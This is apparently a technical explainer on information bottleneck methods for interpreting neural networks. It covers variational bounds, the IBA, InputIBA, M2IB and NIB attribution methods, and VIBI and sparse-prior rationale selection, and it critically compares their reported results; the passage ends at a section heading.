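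Training can ignore H(Y) because it does not depend on the explanation, but measuring the information requires it. *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues, 2024) replaces H(Y) with the entropy of the decoder's predictions, capped at H(Y). For the 0.8 decoder, the result is −0.52 bits without H(Y), 0.20 with the replacement and 0.48 with H(Y). The paper's bound is therefore tighter than the usual training loss but looser than the full bound. It improved accuracy on ImageNet in the paper's experiments, perhaps because the extra term discourages overconfidence.

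### The training loss and the Gaussian formula

Combining the two bounds gives a loss to minimise over N labelled examples:

J = (1/N) Σₙ { E[−log q(yₙ|t)] + β D_KL(p(t|xₙ)‖r(t)) }

The inner average is over explanations t drawn from p(t|xₙ). −J plus the constant H(Y) estimates a lower bound on the true objective, I(T;Y) − β I(X;T), so reducing the loss J raises the estimated bound.

The divergence has a simple formula if the encoder and the reference distribution are both Gaussian. For an encoder with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a reference with mean m and standard deviation s, it is

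D_KL = ½ [σ²/s² + (μ − m)²/s² − 1 + ln(s²/σ²)]

in nats. The usual reference is the standard Gaussian, with m = 0 and s = 1, which reduces the formula to

D_KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

When T has several independent dimensions, the total divergence is the sum of their individual divergences. *KL Divergence Between Gaussians* (Muñoz and Ramele, 2026) derives the general version step by step. The divergence is zero if the encoder outputs standard Gaussian noise for every input. It rises as the mean moves away from zero, and grows without limit as σ shrinks to zero.

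Training also has to deal with the random draw of t. A network learns by working out how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and a random draw interrupts that calculation. The reparameterisation trick, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, used to train networks with random internal codes, moves the randomness outside the network. The computer first draws a number ε from a standard Gaussian and then sets

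t = μ + σε

If μ is 2, σ is 0.5 and ε is 0.6, then t is 2.3. With ε held fixed, raising μ by 0.01 raises t by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 raises t by 0.006, so the effect of each weight can be calculated as in any other network. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per input was enough with batches of 100. This form of the trick needs a continuous T, so choosing which words to keep requires a different technique.

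On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues used an encoder that outputs 256 means and 256 standard deviations, a standard Gaussian reference and a linear classifier as the decoder. With β at 0.001, the error rate was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The error rose sharply once β exceeded about 0.01. They attribute this to the complexity falling below 3.3 bits, the amount needed to distinguish ten digits. Because they measure complexity with an upper bound, the true complexity must also be below 3.3 bits whenever the bound is.

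### Comparing two explanations

Two estimates may differ only because their gaps from the true values differ. Noisy A, which misreports A one time in ten, has a relevance of 0.320 bits, and patchy A, which is sometimes blank but never wrong, has 0.282. Suppose the same decoder scores both, giving 90% to the label that the reported value indicates and even odds after a blank. These are the right probabilities for patchy A, so its estimate is exact. For noisy A the right probability is 82%, and the estimate falls to 0.277 bits. The worse explanation now ranks first because the decoder suits it better. Training a separate decoder for each explanation reduces this problem, though one decoder may still be closer to the right probabilities than the other.

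The gap in the upper bound on complexity depends only on the explanation's overall distribution p(t) and the reference r(t), so it cancels from the difference between two estimates when the explanations share both. With the (0.7, 0.3) reference, the estimate is 1.13 bits for a faithful report of A and 0.66 bits for noisy A. Both are too high by 0.13 bits, so the difference between them is exact.

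Some conclusions hold however large the gaps are, provided that the averages come from enough fresh data. When T comes from X alone, relevance cannot exceed complexity, so an upper bound on an explanation's complexity is also an upper bound on its relevance. With the same reference, a report of A that is wrong 30% of the time has an estimated complexity of 0.24 bits, so its relevance is at most that much. The faithful report is certainly more relevant, because even the 0.8 decoder gives a lower bound of 0.48 bits on its relevance.

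If the upper bound is zero, p(t|x) also equals r(t) for every input, so T certainly carries no information about X. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) relies on this for heatmaps, where a region that scores zero bits is not necessary for the network's prediction, although the network might still use the region when nobody adds noise to it. A positive score does not prove that T carries information about X. If T always had the same value, it would carry none, but the bound computed with the (0.7, 0.3) reference would still be at least 0.51 bits.

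### What each choice biases

A poor reference distribution inflates the estimate of complexity, sometimes by more than the true value. Suppose an encoder represents A by a Gaussian centred at −2 or +2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The true complexity is almost exactly 1 bit, because T conveys only A and the two humps barely overlap. A standard Gaussian reference gives 3.34 bits. The best-fitting single Gaussian gives 2.04 bits, because it puts much of its probability between the humps, where T rarely falls. The reference needs two humps as well to give the correct value.

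References that treat the parts of T as independent also count repetition as new information. If T shows A twice, its complexity is 1 bit, but a reference of two independent fair bits gives an estimate of 2 bits. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) accepts this error for text models because it only makes the estimate too high, but an overestimate can still distort an explanation. Zhang, Li and colleagues found in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) that a Gaussian reference overestimates information more in a network's early layers than in its deep ones. The optimisation then removed too much information, and a broom, the object that mattered most to the prediction, disappeared from the heatmap.

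Better references take more computation. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Wolpert (2017), in *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck*, build a reference from the data by placing a Gaussian around the encoding of each example. The number of operations grows with the square of the batch size, whereas with a fixed reference it grows in proportion to the batch size. Poole and colleagues use the average of p(t|x) over the other inputs in the batch as the reference for each input, which gives an upper bound on the complexity. Including the input itself in the average gives a lower bound instead, so the true complexity lies between the two. The lower bound cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 6 bits for a batch of 64, and the upper bound is unreliable when the batch is too small.

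A weak decoder underestimates relevance, especially for explanations that encode the answer in a complicated way. *Distributed Information Bottleneck Theory for Multi-Modal Task-Aware Semantic Communication* (2025) shows that, for a related score, the gap between the estimate and the true value can become arbitrarily small as the networks grow, under certain conditions, but that imperfect training adds further error. A large decoder can also memorise its training examples. Alemi and colleagues found that letting more information through the bottleneck raised relevance on the training set but not necessarily on the test set, so relevance should be estimated on examples the decoder has not seen.

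Reducing the noise raises the estimated complexity even when T conveys no more information. In the example with means at −2 and +2, cutting the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the standard Gaussian estimate from 3.34 to 6.49 bits, although the true value stays at about 1. When β is zero, there is no penalty for shrinking the noise, and the estimate can become very large. On ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues report a complexity of over 10,000 bits at β = 0 and about 45 bits at β = 0.01, with accuracies of 78.87% and 80.12%. Both complexities look like upper bounds of this kind. The dataset has about a million images, so 20 bits are enough to identify any one of them. If X is a random image from the dataset, the true complexity is therefore at most 20 bits in both cases. That limit does not apply if X can be any photograph, but even then the figures do not show that the second network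 uses hundreds of times less information than the first.

Loose bounds lower the value of β above which an empty explanation scores better than a faithful one. With exact values, a faithful report of A scores better than an empty explanation for any β below 0.53. With the (0.7, 0.3) reference and the 0.8 decoder, it does so only below 0.42. The same β therefore sets a different trade-off in studies that use different references or decoders.

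Fixing the complexity directly can be safer. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, tested this on variational autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, so the target is the input itself. They generated data from a hidden variable that shared 0.72 bits with each observation. Standard training, which corresponds to β = 1, reproduced the distribution of the data but gave a T with a complexity bound of only 0.0003 bits, because the decoder was flexible enough to model the data without T. When they instead penalised the bound for differing from 0.72 bits, the same model reached that value and nearly recovered the hidden variable. They knew the right number of bits because they had generated the data.

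## Scoring image regions in bits

Most heatmaps rank the regions of an image by importance to a model's output, but their scores have no unit, so 0.8 in one heatmap need not mean the same as 0.8 in another. Schulz and colleagues designed Information Bottleneck Attribution, or IBA, to score regions in bits. It works on one image at a time, replacing parts of the network's internal signal with noise while keeping what the classification needs, and measures the information that still gets through.

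### How the method makes a heatmap

An image network processes its input in layers. In a convolutional network, most layers output a grid that roughly follows the layout of the image, with a list of numbers, called features, at each position. IBA leaves the trained network as it is and adds noise at one layer:

1. Choose a layer in the middle of the network, run many images through it, and record the mean and standard deviation of each feature.
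2. For the image in question, replace each feature r with the mixture t = λr + (1 − λ)ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with that feature's mean and standard deviation. The mask value λ lies between 0 and 1, and each feature has its own.
3. Adjust the mask values to minimise the cross-entropy for the target class plus β times the estimated information in the mixture.
4. Add up the information of all the features at each position, and stretch the resulting grid to the size of the image.

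A mask value of 1 lets the feature through unchanged, while a value of 0 replaces it with noise in the range the next layer normally receives from that feature. The mask starts almost fully open, at 0.993, and closes over ten rounds of optimisation. Each round uses ten copies of the image with different noise, so a heatmap takes 100 runs of the network. Schulz and colleagues also blur the mask during optimisation, because later layers skip some positions, which would otherwise give the mask a grid pattern. They also trained a second network to predict the mask. This is faster once the network is trained, but they recommend fitting the mask to each image because that scored better.

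Here T is the noisy set of features and Y is the class. The heatmap shows how the complexity of T is distributed over the image, not its relevance to Y. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the noisy layer has about 400,000 features, and at the recommended β the estimated complexity is tens of thousands of bits per image. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes only 10 bits. Part of the excess comes from redundant features, because the estimate counts the information they share more than once. A region with 3 bits per pixel therefore kept a lot of its detail but did not supply 3 bits per pixel about the class.

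### The score of a single feature

Take a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and set its mask value to 0.5. The mixture t then has a mean of half the activation and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the reference distribution is the standard Gaussian. The Gaussian formula for the upper bound gives, for an activation of 2,

½ (1² + 0.5² − 1 − ln 0.25) = 0.82 nats = 1.18 bits

and for an activation of 0,

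½ (0² + 0.5² − 1 − ln 0.25) = 0.32 nats = 0.46 bits

| Mask value | Activation 0 | Activation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.46 bits | 1.18 bits |
| 0.9 | 2.61 bits | 4.94 bits |

An activation of −2 scores the same as 2, because only the distance from the mean matters.

An exactly average activation still gets a score above zero bits because the noisy value, t, is evidence that the activation was average, just as a normal temperature is useful information to a doctor. With an activation of 0 and a mask value of 0.5, t falls between −0.5 and 0.5 about 68% of the time, while pure noise does so 38% of the time.

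Part of the 0.46 bits is error, however. Mixing equal parts of signal and independent noise reduces the spread, so if the feature is Gaussian and every image gets the same mask, t has a standard deviation of 0.71 across images instead of the assumed 1. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture generally does not keep the feature's mean and variance. With the correct reference, the average activation would score 0.14 bits and an activation of 2 would score 1.58. Averaged over all activations, the method gives 0.64 bits, while the true mutual information is 0.50.

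### What a score of zero guarantees

Because the estimate is an upper bound, a score of zero means that the later layers received only noise from a region's features. If the network still gave the right class, it did so without using those features, so Schulz and colleagues call such regions unnecessary for the prediction.

The guarantee covers only the features at the chosen layer while the noise is present, not what the network uses without the noise. Schulz and colleagues also note that when an image contains several instances of an object, the evidence is redundant and the mask may discard some of it. In a photograph of two dogs, the heatmap could leave one dark even though that dog alone would have been enough for the classification. A feature in the middle of a network also responds to a patch of the image wider than its own grid cell, so information about a dark region can still get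 through a neighbouring position.

The guarantee also depends on the noisy network still predicting the target class. Schulz and colleagues write β as a multiple of 1/k, where k is the number of features in the layer. On ResNet-50, top-1 accuracy with the fitted masks was 98% at β = 10/k but 43% at 100/k. At 1000/k and above, the mask discarded everything, and the probability of the correct class fell to 0. Every region then scores zero, even though some were clearly necessary.

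A score near zero is weaker evidence than an exact zero, which the method never produces because its mask values are always above 0. If the mask value is 0.01 for all 400,000 features, each feature scores about 0.0002 bits on average, which would look black in any heatmap, but the total is 87 bits. An upper bound of 87 bits is too loose to rule out that the dark features carry the 10 bits that identify the class.

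The 98% accuracy also needs careful interpretation, because ResNet-50 reached only 76% on the same images without a mask. The masks could raise accuracy because the optimisation used the correct label and removed evidence for other classes. Using the correct label breaks the chain Y – X – T. The second network, which predicts masks from the features alone, reached 66% at the same β. Using the network's own top class as the target would keep the chain intact, but the mask would still remove evidence against that class.

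In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) objects that adding a bottleneck after training tests a network under conditions it was not trained for. Murphy instead trained small vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, with a bottleneck on every channel that carries information between patches. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes ranged from 69.2% with no exchange to 78.2% in an ordinary network, and exchanging about one nat for every ten patches added one to two percentage points. With this method, the bits are measured under the conditions the network was trained for, but it requires training a new network, so it cannot explain one already in use.

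### The first tests against other heatmaps

Schulz and colleagues tested IBA on ResNet-50 and an older classifier, VGG-16. Counting random heatmaps, they compared it with nine other methods on the first and eleven on the second, some of them in two versions. They used three main measures:

- **Bounding box.** People have drawn boxes around the objects in many ImageNet photographs. If the box contains n pixels, the score is the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that fall inside it. The test used 11,849 images whose box covered less than a third of the picture.
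- **Degradation.** The image is a grid of tiles, and a program replaces them one by one with a constant colour, once starting from the highest-scoring tile and once from the lowest. The score is the area between the two curves of the class probability, scaled so that the network's normal performance is 1 and its output on a fully degraded image is 0.
- **Sensitivity-n.** A program blanks out n randomly chosen pixels many times over. The score is the correlation between the total heatmap score of the missing pixels and the drop in the network's score for the class.

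| Test | IBA, best setting | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding box, ResNet-50 | 0.620 | 0.468 |
| Bounding box, VGG-16 | 0.593 | 0.441 |
| Degradation, ResNet-50, 8×8 tiles | 0.573 | 0.565 |
| Degradation, ResNet-50, 14×14 tiles | 0.573 | 0.577 |
| Degradation, VGG-16, 8×8 tiles | 0.582 | 0.555 |
| Degradation, VGG-16, 14×14 tiles | 0.585 | 0.576 |

Among the other methods, Guided Grad-CAM did best in every row except the bounding-box test on VGG-16. It combines a fine-grained map of edges with Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's features by how strongly the class score depends on them. On Sensitivity-n, IBA did best once more than 2% of the pixels were missing. That comparison used 8×8 tiles, because with single pixels all the methods had low correlations that were hard to tell apart.

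The degradation results are weak evidence for IBA. Schulz and colleagues tuned its settings for the best degradation score, while the other methods mostly used the settings their inventors suggested. Tuning alone could account for leads of 0.008 or 0.009.

IBA leads by much more on the bounding-box test, which it was not tuned for. But a box only shows where the object is, not what the network used. If a network recognises locomotives by the tracks outside the box, an accurate heatmap will do badly on this test. The ranking also depends on the metric. When Schulz and colleagues measured the share of the total score that falls inside the box, plain gradients came first on ResNet-50, because a few pixels with extreme values dominated the sum.

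Demir, Irmakci and colleagues (2021), in *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis*, applied IBA to a network that detects Covid-19 in lung scans. Four physicians compared its heatmaps with Grad-CAM's on 30 scans and preferred IBA in most cases. But they judged how well the heatmaps located the lesions, and the network was right only 74% of the time. Demir and colleagues also found that IBA tends to mark too small a region, as one would expect from a method that penalises every bit it keeps.

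### InputIBA and the problem of resolution

IBA's heatmaps are blurry because the grid in the middle of a network is coarser than the image. An earlier layer would give a sharper heatmap, but the Gaussian reference is less accurate there, which is why the broom vanished from the heatmap. Zhang and colleagues proposed InputIBA in 2021 to avoid this trade-off. It first runs IBA at a deep layer, where the Gaussian reference works reasonably well, then trains a generator to find a pixel mask that produces nearly the same noisy features at that layer. This mask provides a better reference distribution for a second bottleneck directly on the image.

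InputIBA no longer has to stretch a coarse grid, and it does not require a convolutional network. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* had already applied IBA to text. When Zhang and colleagues applied the original IBA to a recurrent network that classifies film reviews, it gave high scores to every word in their example, while InputIBA picked out relevant words. However, InputIBA is slow, taking 24 seconds per image.

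Zhang and colleagues also replaced the bounding-box measure, which depends only on the ranking of pixels and not on how much score lies outside the box. For each of many thresholds, their effective heat ratio divides the total score inside the box by the number of pixels above the threshold, and it then combines the results. InputIBA scored 0.476, IBA 0.356 and Grad-CAM 0.283.

This measure can give high scores to heatmaps that reveal little about what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation, the edge-based component of Guided Grad-CAM, scored 0.421, well above IBA, although Schulz and colleagues had found that its heatmaps hardly change when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. The measure also favours sharp maps, and InputIBA works on pixels while IBA works on a coarser grid, so part of the difference between their scores reflects resolution. In *Better Understanding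 Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) point out that applying methods at different layers skews any comparison, and they evaluate all methods at the same layers.

In another test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), researchers delete the highest-scoring pixels from a whole dataset, train the network again and measure how far its accuracy falls. Without retraining, accuracy could also fall because the network has never seen images with holes in them. Grad-CAM and a method that searches for one smooth mask did slightly better on ROAR than IBA and InputIBA. The difference disappeared when Zhang and colleagues smoothed InputIBA's heatmaps, so the sharpness that helped on the other measure had hurt InputIBA here.

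### A network with a known answer

Nobody knows for certain which pixels an ordinary trained network uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by setting a network's weights by hand. Their network counts the pixels of each of several colours and reports the most common colour. Pixels of that colour support the answer, pixels of the other counted colours weigh against it, and background pixels have no effect.

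IBA passed the test for pixels that count in favour of the answer, with an F1 score above 0.5. This score combines the share of highlighted pixels that are important with the share of important pixels that are highlighted. Grad-CAM and the smooth-mask method also passed, but IBA was the most accurate of the three. None of them can show evidence against the answer. Three of the researchers had also worked on InputIBA, but the test covered the original IBA, which they had not invented.

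Because the correct answer was known, the researchers could also test the measures. They ranked heatmap methods by agreement with that answer and by three common measures, then calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image in order of their score, and deletion removes them in that order.

| Measure | Correlation when unfamiliar colours disturb the network | Correlation when they do not |
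|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The first column is closer to real networks, which often behave unpredictably on images unlike their training data. In that column, ranking methods by insertion was about as good as ranking them at random. The degradation test of 2020 also replaces tiles with a constant colour, so it probably has the same weakness. Sensitivity-n was the most reliable of the three, which makes IBA's good results on it more convincing.

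### Image-text models without labels

Models such as CLIP turn images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings, and training brings the embeddings of matching pairs close together. The pairs have no class labels, so the choice of Y is unclear. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) uses the image and caption as targets for each other. Its method, M2IB, explains an image by adding noise to the image features while keeping the information that brings the image's embedding close to the caption's. It explains a caption in the same way, with the roles of image and caption swapped.

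The complexity term is the same kind of upper bound as in IBA. The relevance term is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Cosine similarity replaces a Gaussian decoder after dropping constants, so the relevance term is no longer measured in bits.

Wang and colleagues mainly measure how similarity changes when only the high-scoring parts remain. Confidence drop is the average fall in similarity, counting any rise as zero, and should be low. Confidence increase is the percentage of pairs whose similarity rises, and should be high. The two should be read together because a heatmap that gives every pixel the full score leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect confidence drop of 0.

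On images from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web pictures with captions, M2IB had a confidence increase of 41.6%, compared with 37.4% for the best of five other methods. On chest X-rays, its highlighted areas had a 22.6% overlap with the boxes around abnormalities, slightly above the 21.7% of the next best method. It did worse on text. Its confidence increase on X-ray captions was 35.5%, compared with 57.2% for RISE, which tries many random masks. A short caption has few possible masks, so trying them is effective. Wang and colleagues warn that M2IB's heatmaps change considerably with the noise level, the layer and β.

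### The narrowing bottleneck

*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) raises four objections to this approach. Random noise makes the result vary between runs, and the choice of β can change the explanation. Because divergences are never negative, the heatmap cannot show evidence against a match. The approach also does not directly show what each feature contributes to the relevance term.

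The replacement, NIB, multiplies all the features at one layer by a single number that rises from 0 to 1 in steps. At each step it calculates how much each feature changes the similarity between image and caption, and a feature's score is the sum of these contributions. The scores add up to the total change in similarity. A score can be negative, as the cat's face may be when the caption of a picture of a dog and a cat mentions only the dog.

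This answers the objections, but the scores are no longer measured in bits. The method removes randomness by letting the noise shrink to zero. Without noise, multiplying the features by 0.5 loses no information about the input, because doubling them restores the original values. The same is true of any multiplier except 0. NIB's scores are instead shares of a similarity, so the zero-bit guarantee does not apply to them.

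NIB did better than M2IB on nearly every measure that Zhu and colleagues reported, but it did not beat every method. RISE had a higher confidence increase on ImageNet images, 54.0% against 53.1%, and M2IB tied with NIB on images from another captioned collection, Flickr8k. NIB also still has settings to choose, including the number of steps. With 20 steps instead of 5, its confidence drop for text rose from 0.21 to 0.47 on Conceptual Captions and from 0.38 to 0.83 on Flickr8k. These scores are worse, even though more steps should approximate the intended sum more closely.

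### Whether later comparisons confirm the ranking

Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026) reran M2IB and NIB while testing their own method, TIB, which estimates how well each image and caption match and relies less on pairs that seem mismatched. They have an interest in how TIB performs, but less of an interest in which of the two older methods performs better. All three papers report results on Conceptual Captions, but on different samples of pairs.

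| Measure | M2IB, by Wang and colleagues | M2IB, by Zhu and colleagues | M2IB, by Huang and colleagues | NIB, by Zhu and colleagues | NIB, by Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image confidence drop (lower is better) | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| Image confidence increase | 41.6 | 39.3 | 37.2 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| Text confidence drop (lower is better) | 1.06 | 1.71 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 1.13 |
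| Text confidence increase | 38.6 | 37.4 | 37.8 | 44.0 | 40.5 |

NIB still has a small lead on images. Its largest advantage was in confidence drop for text, where Zhu and colleagues found it six times better than M2IB, but Huang and colleagues found it worse. M2IB's result on that measure varies from 0.90 to 1.71 depending on who ran it, a larger gap than most of the differences between methods in these papers.

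Huang and colleagues also measured overlap with the correct objects in RefCOCO, a set of photographs with phrases that each describe one object. TIB scored 16.3%, M2IB 14.2%, NIB 12.0% and Grad-CAM 8.9%. The gap between M2IB and NIB is not much larger than the standard deviation of each, which was about 2 points over five runs. NIB beat M2IB on three of the other four RefCOCO measures. On one of three tests modelled on ROAR, Grad-CAM beat M2IB by 8 points.

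None of these studies compares IBA, InputIBA, M2IB and NIB on the same task. The evidence that IBA finds pixels a network uses is reasonably good, because it includes a test on a network whose workings are known. How the later versions rank depends on the measure and on who ran the test.

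## Selecting words and features as an explanation

A heatmap scores every region of an input, but an explanation can also be a selection, such as five words of a film review with the rest blanked out. A mask M, a list of ones and zeros, records which parts to show, and T is the masked input. The bottleneck seems well suited to selections, since a good selection is short but still enough to predict the model's output. However, several methods apply the complexity penalty to the mask, which can carry far less information than the words it leaves visible.

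### How VIBI selects words and patches

Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, proposed a method called VIBI. It needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it can explain any kind of model. The user divides the input into chunks, such as words, sentences or small squares of pixels, and chooses how many chunks, k, the explanation should show. Two networks then train together:

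1. The explainer reads the whole input and gives each chunk a probability of selection.
2. The computer draws k chunks according to these probabilities and blanks out the rest.
3. The approximator sees only the selected chunks and predicts the output of the model under study.

The loss is the approximator's cross-entropy plus β D_KL(p(m|x)‖r(m)), where r(m) is a fixed distribution over masks. The KL penalty is small when the explainer selects masks in much the same way for every input.

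The reparameterisation trick for Gaussians does not apply to a choice between words, so VIBI uses the Gumbel-softmax trick instead. Adding a suitable random number to each chunk's log probability and picking the chunk with the largest total is equivalent to sampling a chunk. Training replaces this choice with a soft version that gives the chunk with the largest total a value near 1 and the others small positive values.

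Bang and colleagues applied VIBI to a network that classifies reviews from IMDB, a film website, as positive or negative with 87% accuracy. In one negative review that the network classified as positive, the five words VIBI selected included "enjoyable" and "exciting". The researchers also applied VIBI to a network that recognises MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. For a 7, some of the patches it selected lay on the horizontal bar that distinguishes a 7 from a 1.

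### How well the selections predict the model

VIBI was compared with four other methods. Saliency maps rank features by how strongly the output responds to small changes in them. LIME makes many altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the outputs for those copies. SHAP assigns each feature a contribution, and the contributions add up to the output. L2X, which Chen and colleagues published in 2018, trains an explainer and an approximator as VIBI does but has no complexity penalty, so it is equivalent to VIBI with β set to zero.

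Bang and colleagues measured fidelity, the percentage of inputs for which an approximation based on the selected chunks gives the same output as the model. For L2X and VIBI, they measured it both with the soft mask from training and with a hard mask that sets unselected chunks to exactly zero.

| Selection | Saliency | LIME | SHAP | L2X, soft | VIBI, soft | L2X, hard | VIBI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
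| Reviews, 1 sentence | 38.7 | 72.7 | 49.5 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 72.7 | 73.1 |
| Reviews, 5 words | 41.9 | 75.6 | 50.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| Reviews, 3 five-word chunks | 41.4 | 67.9 | 49.1 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 69.4 | 66.0 |
| Digits, 4 patches of 4×4 pixels | 86.3 | 60.9 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 94.8 | 65.0 | 77.5 |
| Digits, 10 patches of 4×4 pixels | 94.9 | 70.5 | 95.1 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 83.5 | 93.3 |

The hard-mask columns matter more, because a reader sees only the selected chunks. With four patches, the fidelity of L2X falls from 95.3% to 65.0% when a hard mask replaces the soft one. Much of its soft-mask fidelity therefore came from faint values in patches that should have been hidden, although part of the drop may have occurred because the approximator had trained only on soft masks. VIBI loses less on digits. On reviews, five words give a hard-mask fidelity of 65.7%, compared with about 50% for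 guessing between two classes.

VIBI's advantage over L2X is less certain than the table suggests, because each figure is the best of three runs. In a supplement to the 2019 version of the paper, Bang and colleagues list results for other values of β. With six patches, hard-mask fidelity was 51.1% at β = 0, 85.8% at 0.001 and 70.6% at 0.01. Such large jumps between neighbouring settings suggest that chance in training strongly affects the results. With ten patches, VIBI at β = 0.001 did exactly as well as L2X.

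### How people read the selected words

Bang and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, five words that an explanation method had selected from a review. The workers judged whether the review was positive, negative or neutral, and each method's score was how often their answers matched the network's. The network had classified all these reviews correctly. VIBI scored 44.7%, compared with 35.6% for L2X, 34.2% for saliency maps and 33.8% for LIME.

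The supplement breaks down the answers, and the breakdown changes the picture. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Method | Matched the network | Opposite answer | Neutral | Matches among non-neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 34.2% | 23.6% | 42.2% | 59% |
| LIME | 33.8% | 17.4% | 48.8% | 66% |
| L2X | 35.6% | 18.8% | 45.6% | 65% |
| VIBI | 44.7% | 33.1% | 22.3% | 57% |

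More workers chose positive or negative when shown VIBI's words, but those who did were wrong more often than with any other method. The network never outputs "neutral", so every neutral answer counted as a miss. Workers gave many neutral answers for LIME because it often selected words like "that" and "the". The ranking might have been different if the workers had been forced to choose between positive and negative.

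For digits, 16 graduate students rated the selected patches from 0 to 5, where 5 meant that the patches concisely captured the digit's key characteristics. VIBI averaged 3.53, saliency maps 3.45, L2X 1.94 and LIME 1.37. A patch can capture these characteristics without having influenced the network, so the ratings measure how sensible the selections look to people and are only weak evidence of fidelity.

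A third experiment used explanations to decide which predictions to trust. The model predicted whether a T-cell receptor, a protein on an immune cell, binds to a given fragment of another protein. It found 79% of the binding pairs in the database used to develop it but only 40% in another. In the second database, the model gave higher scores to receptors for which VIBI selected the same amino acids in the same positions as for a known binder. This held for five of the six fragments that the databases share. Bang and colleagues conclude that a positive prediction is safe to follow when the explanations match. But the second database contains only pairs that bind, so it can't show how often a matching explanation accompanies a false positive.

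### Whether "great, great" carries more information

Bang and colleagues argue that counting words is not enough to measure brevity. In their example, a review uses "great" many times. The explanations "great, great" and "great, thought-provoking" are equally long, but according to the paper the first has more mutual information with the review, so the penalty on I(X;T) favours the second.

If an explainer always selects the same words for the same review, an explanation t contributes log₂(1/p(t)) bits to I(X;T), so rare explanations carry more bits than common ones. If one review in 100 gets "great, great" and one in 10,000 gets "great, thought-provoking", the first explanation carries 6.6 bits about the review and the second carries 13.3. The claim that "great, great" carries more is therefore backwards in ordinary cases, and would hold only if "great, great" were the rarer of the two.

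The mistake seems to come from treating mutual information as overlap, as though a word that fills more of the review gave more information about it. Repeating a word adds few bits because the second "great" is easy to predict from the first. The reason to prefer "thought-provoking" is that it may add information about the verdict, which the relevance term, I(T;Y), measures. The penalty that VIBI computes depends only on the selection probabilities, not on the words, so it is the same for two selections of the same positions with the same probabilities, even if only one repeats a word.

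### Controlling length with a sparse prior

In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) built a classifier with two parts. The explainer selects sentences from a text, and the other part predicts the label from those sentences alone. Unlike in VIBI, which imitates an existing model, the selection is part of the model itself, so the prediction depends only on the selected sentences.

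Each sentence has its own probability θ of selection, and the user sets a target π for the share of sentences to show. The penalty for one sentence is

θ log₂(θ/π) + (1 − θ) log₂((1 − θ)/(1 − π))

With π at 0.2, a sentence shown with probability 1 adds 2.32 bits to the penalty, one shown with probability 0 adds 0.32 bits, and one shown with probability 0.2 adds nothing. For a text of ten sentences, the penalty is 7.2 bits for showing exactly two and 23.2 bits for showing all ten. The explainer can show more of one text than of another, as long as the better predictions outweigh the larger penalty.

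The usual alternative adds a fixed penalty for each selected sentence. Paranjape and colleagues compared their method with a version of this alternative that drops the penalty once the selection is below the target length. Both methods used the language model BERT on tasks from ERASER, a collection of texts in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. The scores below are F1 for predicting the label.

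| Task | Whole text | Price per sentence | Sparse prior | Target share | Share shown, price per sentence | Share shown, sparse prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 89.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 20% | 17% | 21% |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 66.8 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 25% | 11% | 26% |
| Film reviews (Movies) | 91.0 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 65.6 | 63.7 | 65.2 | 20% | 4% | 22% |
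| Medical trials (Evidence Inference) | 52.1 | 44.7 | 46.3 | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The sparse prior came within two percentage points of every target length, and its predictions were slightly better on all five tasks. It also agreed better with human-marked evidence, but the agreement was often poor. On film reviews its overlap score was 39.6, lower than the 47.3 that marking the whole text would have scored. Training with some human-marked evidence helped a good deal. When a quarter of the training texts included it, the model nearly matched the prediction scores of a model that reads the whole text on fact checking and reading comprehension.

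Some errors came from selecting evidence for the wrong answer. One review praised the first *Babe* film before criticising its sequel, and the model selected the praise and predicted that the review was positive. The explanation is useful in such cases because it shows where the prediction went wrong.

### Why penalising the mask is not enough

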